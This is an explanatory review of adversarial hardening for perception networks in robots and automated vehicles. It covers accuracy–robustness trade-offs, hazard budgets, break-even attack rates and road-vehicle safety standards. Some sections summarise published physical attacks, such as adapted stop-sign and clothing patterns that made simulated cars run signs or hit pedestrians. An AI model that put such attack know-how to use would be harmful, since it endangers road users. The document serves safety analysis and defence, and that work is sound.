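The safety levels come from a generalisation of adversarial training that protects any chosen set of inputs, not just small changes to the training examples. Here the training guarantees that the network never commands forward movement when the LiDAR readings show an obstacle within 20 cm. At level 1, the guarantee applies only if three neighbouring laser rays show the obstacle, while at the stricter levels a single ray is enough. The standard network has no such guarantee, and an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. However, only the standard network passed all seven scenarios.

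Test accuracy predicted the robot's behaviour poorly. The gesture network lost 5.6 points of accuracy at the smaller perturbation limit, but the count of misread gestures did not rise, partly because it includes only errors that switch the robot's mode. Misreading a gesture as "on" when the robot is already on has no effect, so it is not counted. The following network lost 7.9 points at level 1 and failed two scenarios.

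Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. Transient errors occur at isolated inputs, conditional errors affect a whole region of inputs, and systematic errors affect all inputs. They class the gesture errors as transient because these were spread over all seven scenarios. Requiring the same gesture in several consecutive frames might have removed many of them. The following network's errors were conditional. At levels 1 and 2, it failed only while moving forward, close to the situations that the guarantee covers, and it failed at the stricter levels in every scenario where it failed at level 1. Averaging over successive scans cannot remove conditional errors.

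The gesture result is weak evidence about the drawbacks of successful hardening, because the hardening largely failed. At ε = 2/255, the network labelled only 32.5% of attacked training images correctly, about the same as random guessing among three classes. The researchers had retrained only its last few layers, on 1,825 images.

### Simulated driving in four conditions

In a 2022 follow-up, Lechner and colleagues tested whether newer methods had solved the problem. They trained 456 models for three tasks: driving, gesture recognition and following a person.

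For the driving task, a network predicts the curvature of the road ahead from images of 160 by 48 pixels. It learns from recordings of a human driver in summer and winter. The researchers trained five variants: a small convolutional network, a version about 17 times as large, a version with a smoother activation function and stronger weight decay, a version with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), and a vision transformer. AWP also disturbs the network's weights during training. They trained each variant with standard training and with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255.

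Each model at each perturbation limit then drove 400 times in a simulator, 200 in summer and winter and 200 in autumn and at night. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Most models with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. No model trained with large perturbation limits could drive safely even in these familiar seasons, although the large convolutional network and the transformer performed best. Adversarial training also made driving worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. Standard training gave the best driving across all four conditions.

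These were closed-loop tests, in which the network's output determines the camera's next image. A small steering error moves the car sideways, so the next image differs from those a careful human driver recorded. This can cause a larger error, so a modest loss of accuracy on recorded images may be enough to take the car off the road.

Hardening did better on the gesture task. The researchers measured clean accuracy on 459 new images and accuracy under an attack of up to 8/255 on validation images from the original collection. Because the two sets of images differ, accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy in this table.

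| Network | Training | Clean accuracy, new images | Accuracy under attack, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | ε = 8/255 with AWP | 41.4% | 47.6% |
| Small transformer | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer | ε = 8/255 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Large transformer | ε = 8/255 with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

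Hardening with AWP raised the large transformer's clean accuracy by 3 points. That is within the typical variation between training runs, so it shows at most that hardening did not reduce accuracy. A developer who doesn't need robustness would choose the small transformer, which is 5.2 points more accurate than the hardened large one and has about a fourteenth of its 304 million parameters.

### The "order of magnitude" claim

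According to the summary of the follow-up, the loss of nominal accuracy outweighs the improvement in robustness by an order of magnitude. The introduction makes a narrower comparison between the accuracy lost through adversarial training and the single-digit improvements that newer methods make to adversarial training. Neither quantity measures the harm that attacks would do to an unprotected robot.

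Even this narrower claim holds only in some cases. For the network that follows a person, safety level 2 lowered validation accuracy by 6.9 points, about three times the 2.2 points that the widest version of the network recovered. At level 3, the loss was 31.4 points, 15 times the 2.1-point improvement. In the gesture task, replacing the standard small transformer with the hardened large one lowers clean accuracy by 5.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by almost 89 points.

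The driving results are the strongest evidence against hardening, but even the largest driving network had only 7.7 million parameters, and its input images had about a 270th as many pixels as a 1,920 by 1,080 camera frame. The runs also involved no attacks, so they measured how much hardening worsens driving under normal conditions but not how much harm it prevents. Weighing the two would require runs with attacks and an estimate of how often vehicles face them.

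### Newer tests of complete driving systems

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) hardened two much larger systems, UniAD and VAD, which plan a path from camera images. The test measures the average distance over the next three seconds between the planned path and the one a human driver took in a recording.

| System | Training | Error on clean images | Error under AutoAttack |
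|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Standard | 1.08 m | 2.55 m |
| UniAD | Four common forms of adversarial training | 1.38–1.46 m | 2.15–2.68 m |
| UniAD | The paper's method | 1.28 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD | Standard | 0.73 m | 1.35 m |
| VAD | Four common forms of adversarial training | 1.14–1.28 m | 1.42–1.48 m |
| VAD | The paper's method | 1.08 m | 1.24 m |

The common forms of adversarial training made VAD worse both with and without this attack. The paper's own method, which also disturbs the signals between a system's modules during training, reduced the error under attack but still raised it on clean images. However, the paper's results for VAD look doubtful, because the error was lower under a PGD attack (0.89 m) than on clean images (1.08 m), and a well-executed attack should never reduce the error.

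These are open-loop figures, because the planned path does not affect the recording. They cannot show whether an extra 20 or 50 cm of error would cause a collision or whether the system would correct it a moment later. In closed-loop simulation on *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through motorway work zones, two planners had overall scores only 0.02 apart but balanced progress and safety differently. Open-loop replay cannot reveal this difference, because the recording fixes how far the car travels.

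Closed-loop tests under attack exist for systems that nobody has hardened. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked the cameras of two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Their measure is the driving score:

$$\text{driving score} = \text{share of route completed} \times \text{product of penalties}$$

Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, each collision with another vehicle by 0.6 and each red light the agent runs by 0.7. The attacks reduced the score by up to 99%, and disturbing only some of the frames caused severe failures. Both agents also receive LiDAR data, which the attacks did not alter, but this second sensor did not reliably protect them. Such agents convert sensor data directly into controls or a path, with no separate tracker to filter out bad frames, so a few bad frames may affect the driving.

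The driving score alone does not show how dangerous the failures were. It approaches zero both when the car hits several people and when the car stops shortly after the start and stays there. Sahu and colleagues also tested only one 1,130 m route. A developer would learn much more from a closed-loop comparison of standard and hardened versions of the same system, each tested with and without attacks.

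### From missed signs to traffic violations

*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that research on sensor attacks rarely establishes whether an attack would make the vehicle behave dangerously. Some papers count a single wrong label as a successful attack.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues in 2023 show that a detector's miss rate can be a misleading guide to vehicle behaviour. They filmed printed stop signs with published attack patterns and measured how often four detectors missed the signs at each distance. They then removed detections at the same rates in a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The most effective pattern made its detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time on average. Yet none of the patterns made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because they worked badly at close range.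 One YOLOv3 detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m, just before the braking distance at 30 mph, so the tracker registered the sign in time.

The result changed when the researchers adapted the attacks to the behaviour of the whole vehicle. The table compares the original attacks with versions that use one or both adaptations.

| Detector and speed | Attack | Average share of missed detections | Runs with a violation |
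|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | Original | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | One adaptation | 74.2% | 90% |
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | Both adaptations | 87.8% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | Original | 41.0% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | One adaptation | 42.0% | 30% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | Both adaptations | 62.3% | 100% |

When YOLOv2's average miss rate rose by only 3 points, the share of runs with a violation rose from none to nine out of ten. The miss rate rose much more at the distances that matter for braking, from 33.1% to 54.7%. Each entry in the last column is based on only ten runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

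Whether an attack causes a violation also depends on the vehicle's braking and tracker settings. At 35 mph, an original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6.0 m/s². With braking at 3.4 m/s², the car had to recognise the sign earlier, and the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, an open-source driving system.

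Original attacks could also endanger pedestrians. In simulated encounters with a person in a T-shirt with an original pattern, a car using YOLOv5 hit the person in 0% of runs at 25 mph, 10% at 30 mph and 60% at 35 mph. With an adapted pattern, it hit the person in 70%, 80% and 90% of runs at the same speeds.

The simulation probably understates the effect of the original attacks, because it removes detections independently in each frame. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance of six misses in a row is only about 5%. A printed pattern more plausibly makes a detector miss the sign over a whole stretch of road, which makes a tracker much more likely to lose it.

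### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that manipulated signs consistently deceived a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that such attacks rarely work on other cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent models from brands that sell well in the US, using attacks that hide stop signs and speed limit signs. The attackers had no access to the cars' software and designed the patterns on publicly available detectors.

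Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car never succeeded. The other two succeeded in all three attempts, both against stop sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between detectors in the original papers.

One reason may be that some cars remember signs. Three of the four kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers had shown it for one second and removed it, until the car passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. To make the car report a false sign, one success is enough. If there are n such moments and the attack succeeds independently with probability p at each,

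$$P(\text{sign hidden}) = p^n \qquad\quad P(\text{false sign reported}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a car remembers every sign it detects, and an attack succeeds independently in each frame with probability p = 0.9, then over n = 10 frames the attack hides a real sign in 35% of approaches but almost always makes the car report a false one. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier hiding attacks to account for this memory, some success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the detector completely.

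Remembering signs can't fully explain why cars resisted the attacks. The car without this memory resisted all six attacks on stop signs, and the car that two attacks defeated does remember signs. Memory also makes false detections more harmful in ordinary driving, because a single one persists until the car passes the supposed sign. A hardened detector that makes more false detections than a standard one could therefore perform worse in such a car than its average precision suggests.

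The tests leave considerable uncertainty about each car. An attack that fails three times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%. For safety, the researchers drove at only 5 mph. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m at that speed, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The camera then has far fewer chances to recognise the sign, so hiding it may be easier. The tests also recorded only whether the car displayed the sign, not how it drove.

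### Defences and distance to the car ahead

A defence's effect can vary with distance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the model that OpenPilot, a driver assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle was within 20 m, the strongest attack produced an average error of 34.45 m. Adversarial training on a mixture of attacks reduced this to 5.84 m.

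The paper warns that the same training caused much larger errors at long range, with an average of −43.04 m at 60 to 80 m. That figure comes from images with random noise, where the model's average error was 0.14 m before the training. But under the three deliberate attacks, the training reduced the average error at this range from 4.65–8.49 m to at most 1.47 m. The warning thus depends on a single value, which could be a real weakness or a mistake in the table.

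The sign of a distance error matters for safety. A positive error makes the vehicle ahead seem farther away than it is, so the car may brake too late. A negative error makes it seem closer and may cause needless braking, which can be dangerous if another car follows closely. The average signed error can also be small when large errors in both directions cancel.

Chen and colleagues also used a generative model to repair attacked images before the distance estimate. This reduced the average error at distances within 20 m to 4.98 m, slightly lower than with adversarial training, but repairing one image took 1 to 2 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels 13 to 27 m in that time, and hard braking from that speed takes another 15 m.

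## Weighing attacks and ordinary failures in one hazard budget

If tests show that a hardened detector misses more pedestrians than a standard one without attacks but fewer under attack, the developer's choice between them depends on how common attacks are. A hazard budget makes the two kinds of miss comparable by counting how often each leads to the same dangerous event.

### Sharing out a tolerable rate

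Suppose engineers accept at most 100 failures to detect a pedestrian in time per billion hours of driving. A fault tree puts this failure at the top and its possible causes below. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the rates of rare causes roughly add up. Under an AND gate, several conditions must hold together, so engineers multiply the rate of one by the probabilities of the others.

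Attack trees break down an attacker's goal in the same way. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) uses the example of a drone that crashes into a person after an attacker floods it with data packets. The attacker has to generate the traffic and identify the components that receive data, so an AND gate joins the two steps. In a combined tree, such attacks appear under the same top event as technical faults.

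For the pedestrian, an OR gate joins three branches:

| Invented example | What has to happen | Events allowed per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A sensor or computer fails as the vehicle approaches a pedestrian | 10 |
| Ordinary miss | Perception works as built but finds the pedestrian too late | 70 |
| Attack | Someone attacks the perception input, and the attack hides the pedestrian | 20 |

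If the vehicle has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 hours, a billion hours contain 10 million such encounters. The budget then allows perception to miss 7 in a million of them when there is no attack. If an attack hides the pedestrian 95% of the time, the attack branch allows about 21 attacked encounters in the 10 million. If a hardened detector cuts the attack's success rate to 45%, the limit rises to about 44.

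*Cyber LOPA* (2020) applies the same idea to industrial plants. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the yearly rate of each event that could start an accident by the probability that the protective layers fail, then compares the result with a target. The usual method leaves out attacks, which amounts to giving them a probability of zero. Cyber LOPA counts them toward the same target, but it needs attack probabilities as inputs.

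### The break-even attack share

The attack share, q, is the fraction of relevant encounters in which someone is attacking the perception input. Let n be the probability of a miss without an attack and a the probability of a miss under attack. The severity ratio, s, is the average harm from an attacked miss divided by the average harm from an ordinary one. The expected harm per encounter, measured in ordinary misses, is

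$$H = (1-q)\,n + q\,s\,a$$

Hardening raises n by Δn and lowers a by Δa. It reduces the total only if the harm it prevents under attack, qsΔa, exceeds the harm it adds otherwise, (1 − q)Δn. Solving for q gives the break-even attack share:

$$q > q^* = \frac{\Delta n}{\Delta n + s\,\Delta a}$$

Suppose hardening raises the miss rate on ordinary inputs from 2% to 4% and lowers the miss rate on attacked inputs from 95% to 45%. The first row below shows this case, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

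| Invented example | Δn | Δa | s | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2 points | 50 points | 1 | 3.8% |
| Attacked misses ten times as harmful | 2 points | 50 points | 10 | 0.4% |
| Hardening with little loss | 0.1 points | 50 points | 1 | 0.2% |

In the basic case with an attack share of 1%, the standard detector misses 293 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters and the hardened one misses 441. At 5%, the standard detector misses 665 and the hardened one 605. The severity ratio could exceed 1 if attackers choose fast roads, where collisions are more often fatal. The budget must then limit weighted harm instead of the number of events.

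The miss rates in the formula have to describe whole approaches to a pedestrian, because a miss in a single image may not affect the vehicle. They also have to be specific to the attack. Noise training made Li and colleagues' FCOS detector worse against a printed patch, so Δa was negative for that attack, and the hardening could not be justified by it however often it occurred. Hardening the detector also does nothing against an attacker who bypasses it by taking control of the vehicle's computer.

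The break-even share shows which detector is less hazardous, but that detector may still exceed the budget. In the fault tree above, suppose hardening doubles ordinary misses from 7 to 14 in a million. The break-even share is then about 14 in a million, but the hardened detector's ordinary misses alone would cause 140 events per billion hours, more than the whole budget. The standard detector stays within the budget only if q is at most about 2 in a million. This is below the break-even share, so whenever the standard detector is acceptable, this kind of hardening makes the vehicle more dangerous.

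If hardening raises ordinary misses only from 7 to 7.3 in a million, the break-even share is 0.6 in a million. When q is 3 in a million, the standard detector produces about 109 events per billion hours and exceeds the budget, while the hardened one produces 97 and meets it. The closer ordinary misses already are to their limit, the less accuracy a developer can give up for robustness, however serious the threat.

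### When the added misses fall on a rare class

Δn is an average over all encounters, so a large loss on a rare class can make up most of it. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1% of encounters with pedestrians, and hardening raises ordinary misses by 25 points for them and 0.1 points for everyone else. Δn is then 0.35 points, and wheelchair users account for about 70% of it. With Δa at 50 points and s at 1, the break-even share is 0.7%, compared with 0.2% if misses rose by 0.1 points for everyone.

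At an attack share of 1%, hardening would still reduce the total number of missed pedestrians. In 10,000 encounters, the detector would miss 24 more of the 100 wheelchair users but about 40 fewer of the other pedestrians. For wheelchair users alone, the break-even attack share is 33%, even if hardening protects them from attacks as well as it protects everyone else. It may protect them less well, since Cho and colleagues found that a hardened classifier can be less robust on rare classes than a standard one.

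A single hazard total would allow engineers to make most people slightly safer by putting a small group in much greater danger. A separate hazard limit for each vulnerable group would prevent this.

### Treating worst-case error as a failure rate

One way to avoid estimating q is to treat a model's error under attack as its failure rate. Meyers and colleagues (2023) tested hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and concluded that every one missed safety-critical standards by orders of magnitude. They assumed a limit of 10⁻⁹ life-threatening failures per second, or 3.6 per million hours, and estimated worst-case rates of roughly 0.1 failures per second on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

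Meyers and colleagues calculate the failure rate by dividing the number of misclassified images by the time the computer takes to process them. A network that gets 5% of images wrong has 50 failures per second if it needs one millisecond per image, but only 5 if it needs ten. They acknowledge that faster hardware raises the figure, and report that their defences lowered it mainly by taking more time. But a slower computer does not make a vehicle safer, so this figure is not a hazard rate.

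Meyers and colleagues argue that dust, lens flare or a failing sensor could accidentally have the same effect as an attack. They therefore treat the error rate under attack as an upper bound on the error rate in bad but ordinary conditions. The true rate could be far lower, because an attack searches for errors that random disturbances would rarely cause. It could also be higher than the supposed bound, because fog can alter an image more than the attacks could, and the attacks may have missed some errors. In the break-even formula, counting only errors under attack is the same as setting q to 1.

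Meyers and colleagues' estimate without attacks, about 10⁻⁴ failures per second, also exceeds the limit. They base it loosely on accuracies of 99.96% on MNIST and 99.83% on CIFAR-10. But an error in 0.04% of images amounts to about 4 × 10⁻⁴ errors per second only if the network processes one image per second, and misclassifying a small image is not equivalent to having an accident. They also require each component to meet the limit alone, whereas a fault tree can include a second sensor that detects a pedestrian the first one misses. No defence they tested worked against every attack, but their experiments did not measure how often a vehicle with one of these defences would have an accident.

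Engineers can connect a network's local errors to a failure rate through an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and calculate

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here p_i is the probability that an input falls in region i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that region that the network gets wrong. Robustness tests can help estimate λ_i, but only if they measure how much of the region causes errors rather than just finding one error.

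Suppose 99% of encounters take place in daylight, where the network misses one pedestrian in a million, and 1% take place at dusk, where it misses one in a thousand. The overall rate is about 11 misses per million encounters, and 10 of those happen at dusk. An attacker does not choose inputs according to this profile, so engineers must calculate the miss rate for attacked encounters separately and then weight it by q.

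### Whether the attack share is a probability

Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails by observing thousands of copies of it. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, argues that this approach does not work for security. Targeted attacks do not occur at random, and a newly discovered vulnerability can change the threat immediately, so past data may be of little use for predicting the future. He adds that subjective probabilities cause problems when safety-critical systems need approval, because a safety authority has to accept the assessment.

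Attackers also choose where to attack. If a pattern hides pedestrians in 45% of test encounters, an attacker can look for a dark bend where it works much better. The miss rate measured under attack on a representative test set may therefore underestimate the miss rate in real attacks.

Attacks can also come in clusters. Suppose one kind of attack affects ten unrelated encounters every year. Another has a 1% chance each year of affecting 1,000 encounters, because someone publishes a pattern that defeats every vehicle with the same detector. Both average ten attacked encounters a year, but the second usually doesn't happen for decades, so a good safety record would provide little evidence about its risk.

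*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) models attackers who weigh the cost of an attack against its chance of success. It distinguishes attackers who make a single attempt from those who attack many similar systems and want to keep the expected cost low. A fleet of identical vehicles suits the second kind, who can design a pattern once and reuse it. The paper also warns that a single metric for safety and security ignores the differences between them.

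Finally, attackers respond to the defence. In the basic case above, the hardened detector is better at an attack share of 5%. It loses this advantage if attackers adapt their patterns to it and raise their success rate from 45% to more than 57%. Hardening can also discourage attackers. At an attack share of 3%, the hardened detector has 523 misses in 10,000 encounters, compared with 479 for the unhardened one. If half of the attackers give up because their patterns often fail, the hardened detector's misses fall to 462.

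### The case for using a rate anyway

A developer who refuses to estimate q still has to install one of the detectors. If the goal is to minimise total hazard, choosing the standard detector means assuming that q is below the break-even share, and choosing the hardened one means assuming that it is above. An explicit estimate at least lets others challenge that assumption.

Such an estimate is possible even though attackers make deliberate choices rather than acting at random. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes a framework in which probability expresses the assessor's uncertainty about how many attacks will occur and how many will succeed. Two assessors with different information can then reasonably give different values. The framework does not resolve Braband's concern about approval.

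A rough estimate of the attack share may also be enough to make the decision. A break-even share of 3.8% is about one attack in 26 encounters. If engineers examine 80 representative encounters and find no attack, they can be about 95% confident that the share is below 3.8%. Ruling out a share of 0.2% takes about 1,500 encounters, and ruling out 0.6 in a million takes 5 million. These figures hold only if the engineers would recognise an attack and attackers do not become more active. The method is most useful when hardening greatly reduces ordinary performance. When the loss is tiny, even very rare attacks could justify hardening, and attacks that rare are difficult to rule out.

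### What is known about real attacks

Most evidence on attacks against perception comes from researchers who carried out the attacks themselves. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels of concreteness for AI security research, from theoretical work without a particular application to a vulnerability that someone has exploited in practice. Tests on commercial cars, like those of Wang and colleagues, come closer to practice than simulations, but they still measure whether an attack would work, not how often anyone tries it.

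Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed over 170 papers and introduced qualitative measures of how exposed vehicles are to an attack and how severe it would be. They found a critical need for more realistic security evaluations. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combined a safety analysis with a security analysis of camera perception. They gave a high risk rating to a sticker that makes a network mistake a vehicle for empty road. They acknowledge that all their ratings reflect their own judgement, not incident data.

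Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, come closer to giving a number for q. They identified eight types of physical attack in 56 papers and scored how likely a real attacker would be to use each one. Each score is the product of three ratings, for ease of deployment, stealth and cost, and each rating is 1, 2/3 or 1/3.

| Attack type | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Cost to attacker | Score |
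|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image, such as a poster of a person | High | High | Low | 1.00 |
| Patch | High | Medium | Low | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over the whole object | Medium | Medium | Low | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | High | High | High | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Low | Low | Medium | 0.07 |
| Light projection, laser or sound | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |

Laser attacks score low partly because the equipment costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to passers-by. Such practical limits are a useful reason not to treat every successful laboratory attack as an equal threat. But the scores are not probabilities. If they were, a score of 1 would mean that someone is certain to use the attack. Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and say that obtaining actual values would require a user study.

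Even the ranking depends on the numbers assigned to the labels. If "medium" counted as 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage would score 0.25 and rank below the 3D object. Braband criticises a draft security standard for the same kind of mistake. The standard multiplied ranks for likelihood and impact, although ranks show only the order of values, not how much larger one is than another.

The highest-scoring attack, a poster of a person, also belongs in a different hazard budget. It makes a vehicle brake for someone who is not there, while the budget above covers pedestrians the vehicle fails to detect. Adversarial training would probably not help much against this attack, because the poster looks like a person.

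*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of these cases involved training data and three involved manipulated inputs. Two of the input cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning, and the respondents doubted that the errors were deliberate.

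The survey cannot provide a value for q. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and online communities, and only about 6% worked for computer vision organisations. The answers also count people who have seen an incident, not attacks per encounter or per hour of driving. The doubtful vehicle cases suggest that a successful attack may also look like an ordinary error, so a manufacturer that does not investigate its misses could record attacks as perception failures.

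Incident databases are small. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Many resulted from neglect of established security and privacy practices. *Position* (2024) proposes a common format for reporting such incidents, which would make them easier to compare and count. But reports alone would not be enough to calculate the share of encounters that involve an attack, because that also requires the number of encounters without one.

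Records of attacks are selective as well. *How hard can it be?* (2024) uses published campaigns to estimate the probabilities of attack steps and notes that analysts often have records only of successful steps. Its estimates can show which of two systems is less secure, but they generally do not give the real-world probability of a successful attack.

There may also be few reports because attackers have had little opportunity. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners may worry little about such attacks because companies give outsiders little access to their models. Limited access is less reassuring for vehicles, because their cameras record whatever anyone places beside the road. Attackers can also use public detectors to design patterns, although such patterns rarely worked in Wang and colleagues' tests.

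Attacks on other parts of vehicles are better documented. NISCG (2026), a group through which EU countries cooperate on cybersecurity, states that research and recorded incidents show that attackers can hack connected vehicles and even take full remote control of them. It identifies communication systems and back-end servers as typical routes. Such attacks belong in the hazard budget too, but hardening the detector does not stop them. Manufacturers may therefore prevent more harm by spending security money on access control than on adversarial training.

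This evidence does not establish a usable rate for attacks on perception. It also does not support an attack share of several per cent on public roads, which would be needed to justify a two-point rise in ordinary misses when s is 1. Shares of a few in a million are plausible enough that a developer could not dismiss hardening that barely reduces ordinary performance.

### Choosing without knowing the attack share

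The simplest approach is to replace the single value of q with a range. If the whole range lies on one side of the break-even share, the uncertainty does not affect the decision. If the range includes the break-even share, the developer needs a further rule. A worst-case rule picks the detector with the lower hazard at the most harmful value of q in the range. Minimax regret picks the detector whose largest excess hazard over the better choice, across the range, is smallest. The table shows both rules applied to the basic case, where the break-even share is 3.8%.

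| Invented range for q | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | Standard | Standard |
| 0.01% to 5% | Hardened | Standard |
| 0.01% to 10% | Hardened | Hardened |
| 5% to 10% | Hardened | Hardened |

If q is between 0.01% and 5%, the largest regret from choosing the standard detector is 60 extra missed pedestrians per 10,000 encounters, when q is 5%. The largest regret from choosing the hardened detector is about 200, when q is 0.01%. Minimax regret therefore favours the standard detector. If q could be as high as 10%, the largest regret from choosing the standard detector rises to 320, and the rule favours hardening.

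With two options and hazard that changes linearly with q, minimax regret favours hardening exactly when the midpoint of the range for q is above the break-even share. If the range is wide, the midpoint depends almost entirely on the upper end, so an engineer who doubles the upper end to be cautious may reverse the decision without any new evidence. The worst-case rule is even more sensitive to the upper end. If the range extends to q = 1, the rule permits any increase in ordinary misses that is smaller than the harm prevented under attack.

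Engineers can instead assume a limit on what the attacker can do, without specifying how often attacks occur. Braband describes a German railway guideline that sets one of four security levels in this way. An attacker with few resources but knowledge of the particular system calls for level 3. The requirement drops by one level if the attacker has to be on site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the possible harm is limited. If this attacker had to place a sticker beside the track, the requirement would therefore be level 2.

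For a pedestrian detector, such a requirement might be that no printed pattern on clothing may hide a person in more than a given share of approaches, even if the attacker knows the detector completely. Engineers can test this without knowing q. But someone must still judge which attackers are realistic in order to decide which ones the vehicle must withstand. In Braband's account, the railway operator and the safety authority make that decision.

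An attacker's effort is also hard to express as one number. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured attacks that tamper with a road sign classifier's training data. They found no common unit for an attack's duration, computing power and number of steps, so they reported these separately. A perception requirement may likewise have to specify the attacker's knowledge, equipment and access one by one.

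Bloomfield and colleagues have developed security-informed safety, an approach that analyses attacks and accidents together without requiring a precise attack rate. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a seven-step version for automated vehicles. Safety and security specialists work as one team and add prompts about deliberate interference to the usual hazard study. They then identify specific attack scenarios and rank them by the capabilities an attacker would need and the possible consequences. The ranking shows which attacks to address first, but not how many additional ordinary misses to accept in exchange for a defence against them.

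Braband prefers to separate security requirements from safety requirements as far as possible. For perception, this would remove attacks from the hazard budget and make resistance to them a condition the vehicle must meet. The extra ordinary misses from hardening would stay in the budget. If hardening raises ordinary misses from 70 to 73 events per billion hours, engineers have to remove 3 events elsewhere, for example with a better second sensor, or find a defence that reduces accuracy less.

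## How standards and engineers settle the conflict

Safety standards cover the extra missed detections that adversarial hardening causes on ordinary inputs, and cybersecurity standards cover the protection it gives against attacks. None of the main road-vehicle standards appears to have a rule for how much accuracy a developer may give up for robustness, or the reverse. They mostly require developers to analyse the risks that each standard covers and justify the result.

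### Safety and security standards

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, how often the vehicle is in situations where that harm could occur (exposure), and how well people could still avert it (controllability). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. But the safety management part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), excludes nominal performance from its scope. A detector that runs without a fault but misses more pedestrians after hardening is therefore mostly outside ISO 26262.

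The same part requires a safety culture that promotes effective communication with related disciplines. Ward (2019), in the engineers' mailing-list post *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, explains that cybersecurity is one such discipline. The annex describing possible points of contact is only guidance. In the exchange Ward was answering, Martyn Thomas objected that telling developers only to consider security leaves them searching for an approved way to comply. A company could probably satisfy the requirement with regular meetings between its safety and cybersecurity teams, even if nobody compared the detector's miss rates before and after hardening.

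ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers the ordinary misses that ISO 26262 leaves out. Developers look for conditions that expose a weakness, such as low sun or a partly hidden pedestrian. They set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and collect evidence that the vehicle meets them. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so an assessment under ISO 21448 alone counts the accuracy lost to hardening but gives no credit for the attacks that hardening stops.

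ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, has the opposite gap. It defines risk as a combination of impact and attack feasibility, or how easily someone could carry out the attack. Feasibility has four levels, from very low to high. One accepted rating method is based on the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, access and equipment that an attacker needs. An attacker who prints a pattern designed on a public detector needs little of most of these. An attack with a pattern designed on the manufacturer's own network is less feasible, because the attacker first has to obtain the network.

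A feasibility rating cannot replace the attack share, q, in the break-even formula. Dropping a stone from a motorway bridge is highly feasible, but very few drivers ever experience it. Hardening can lower the rating if attackers then need months instead of days, but the rating does not count the extra misses that hardening causes when there is no attack.

ISO/SAE 21434 also doesn't require hardening. It prescribes no specific technology or solution, according to *Road Vehicles* (2021), a summary from its co-publisher, SAE International. Developers may avoid, reduce, share or retain a risk, so they can keep an unhardened detector if they justify retaining the risk.

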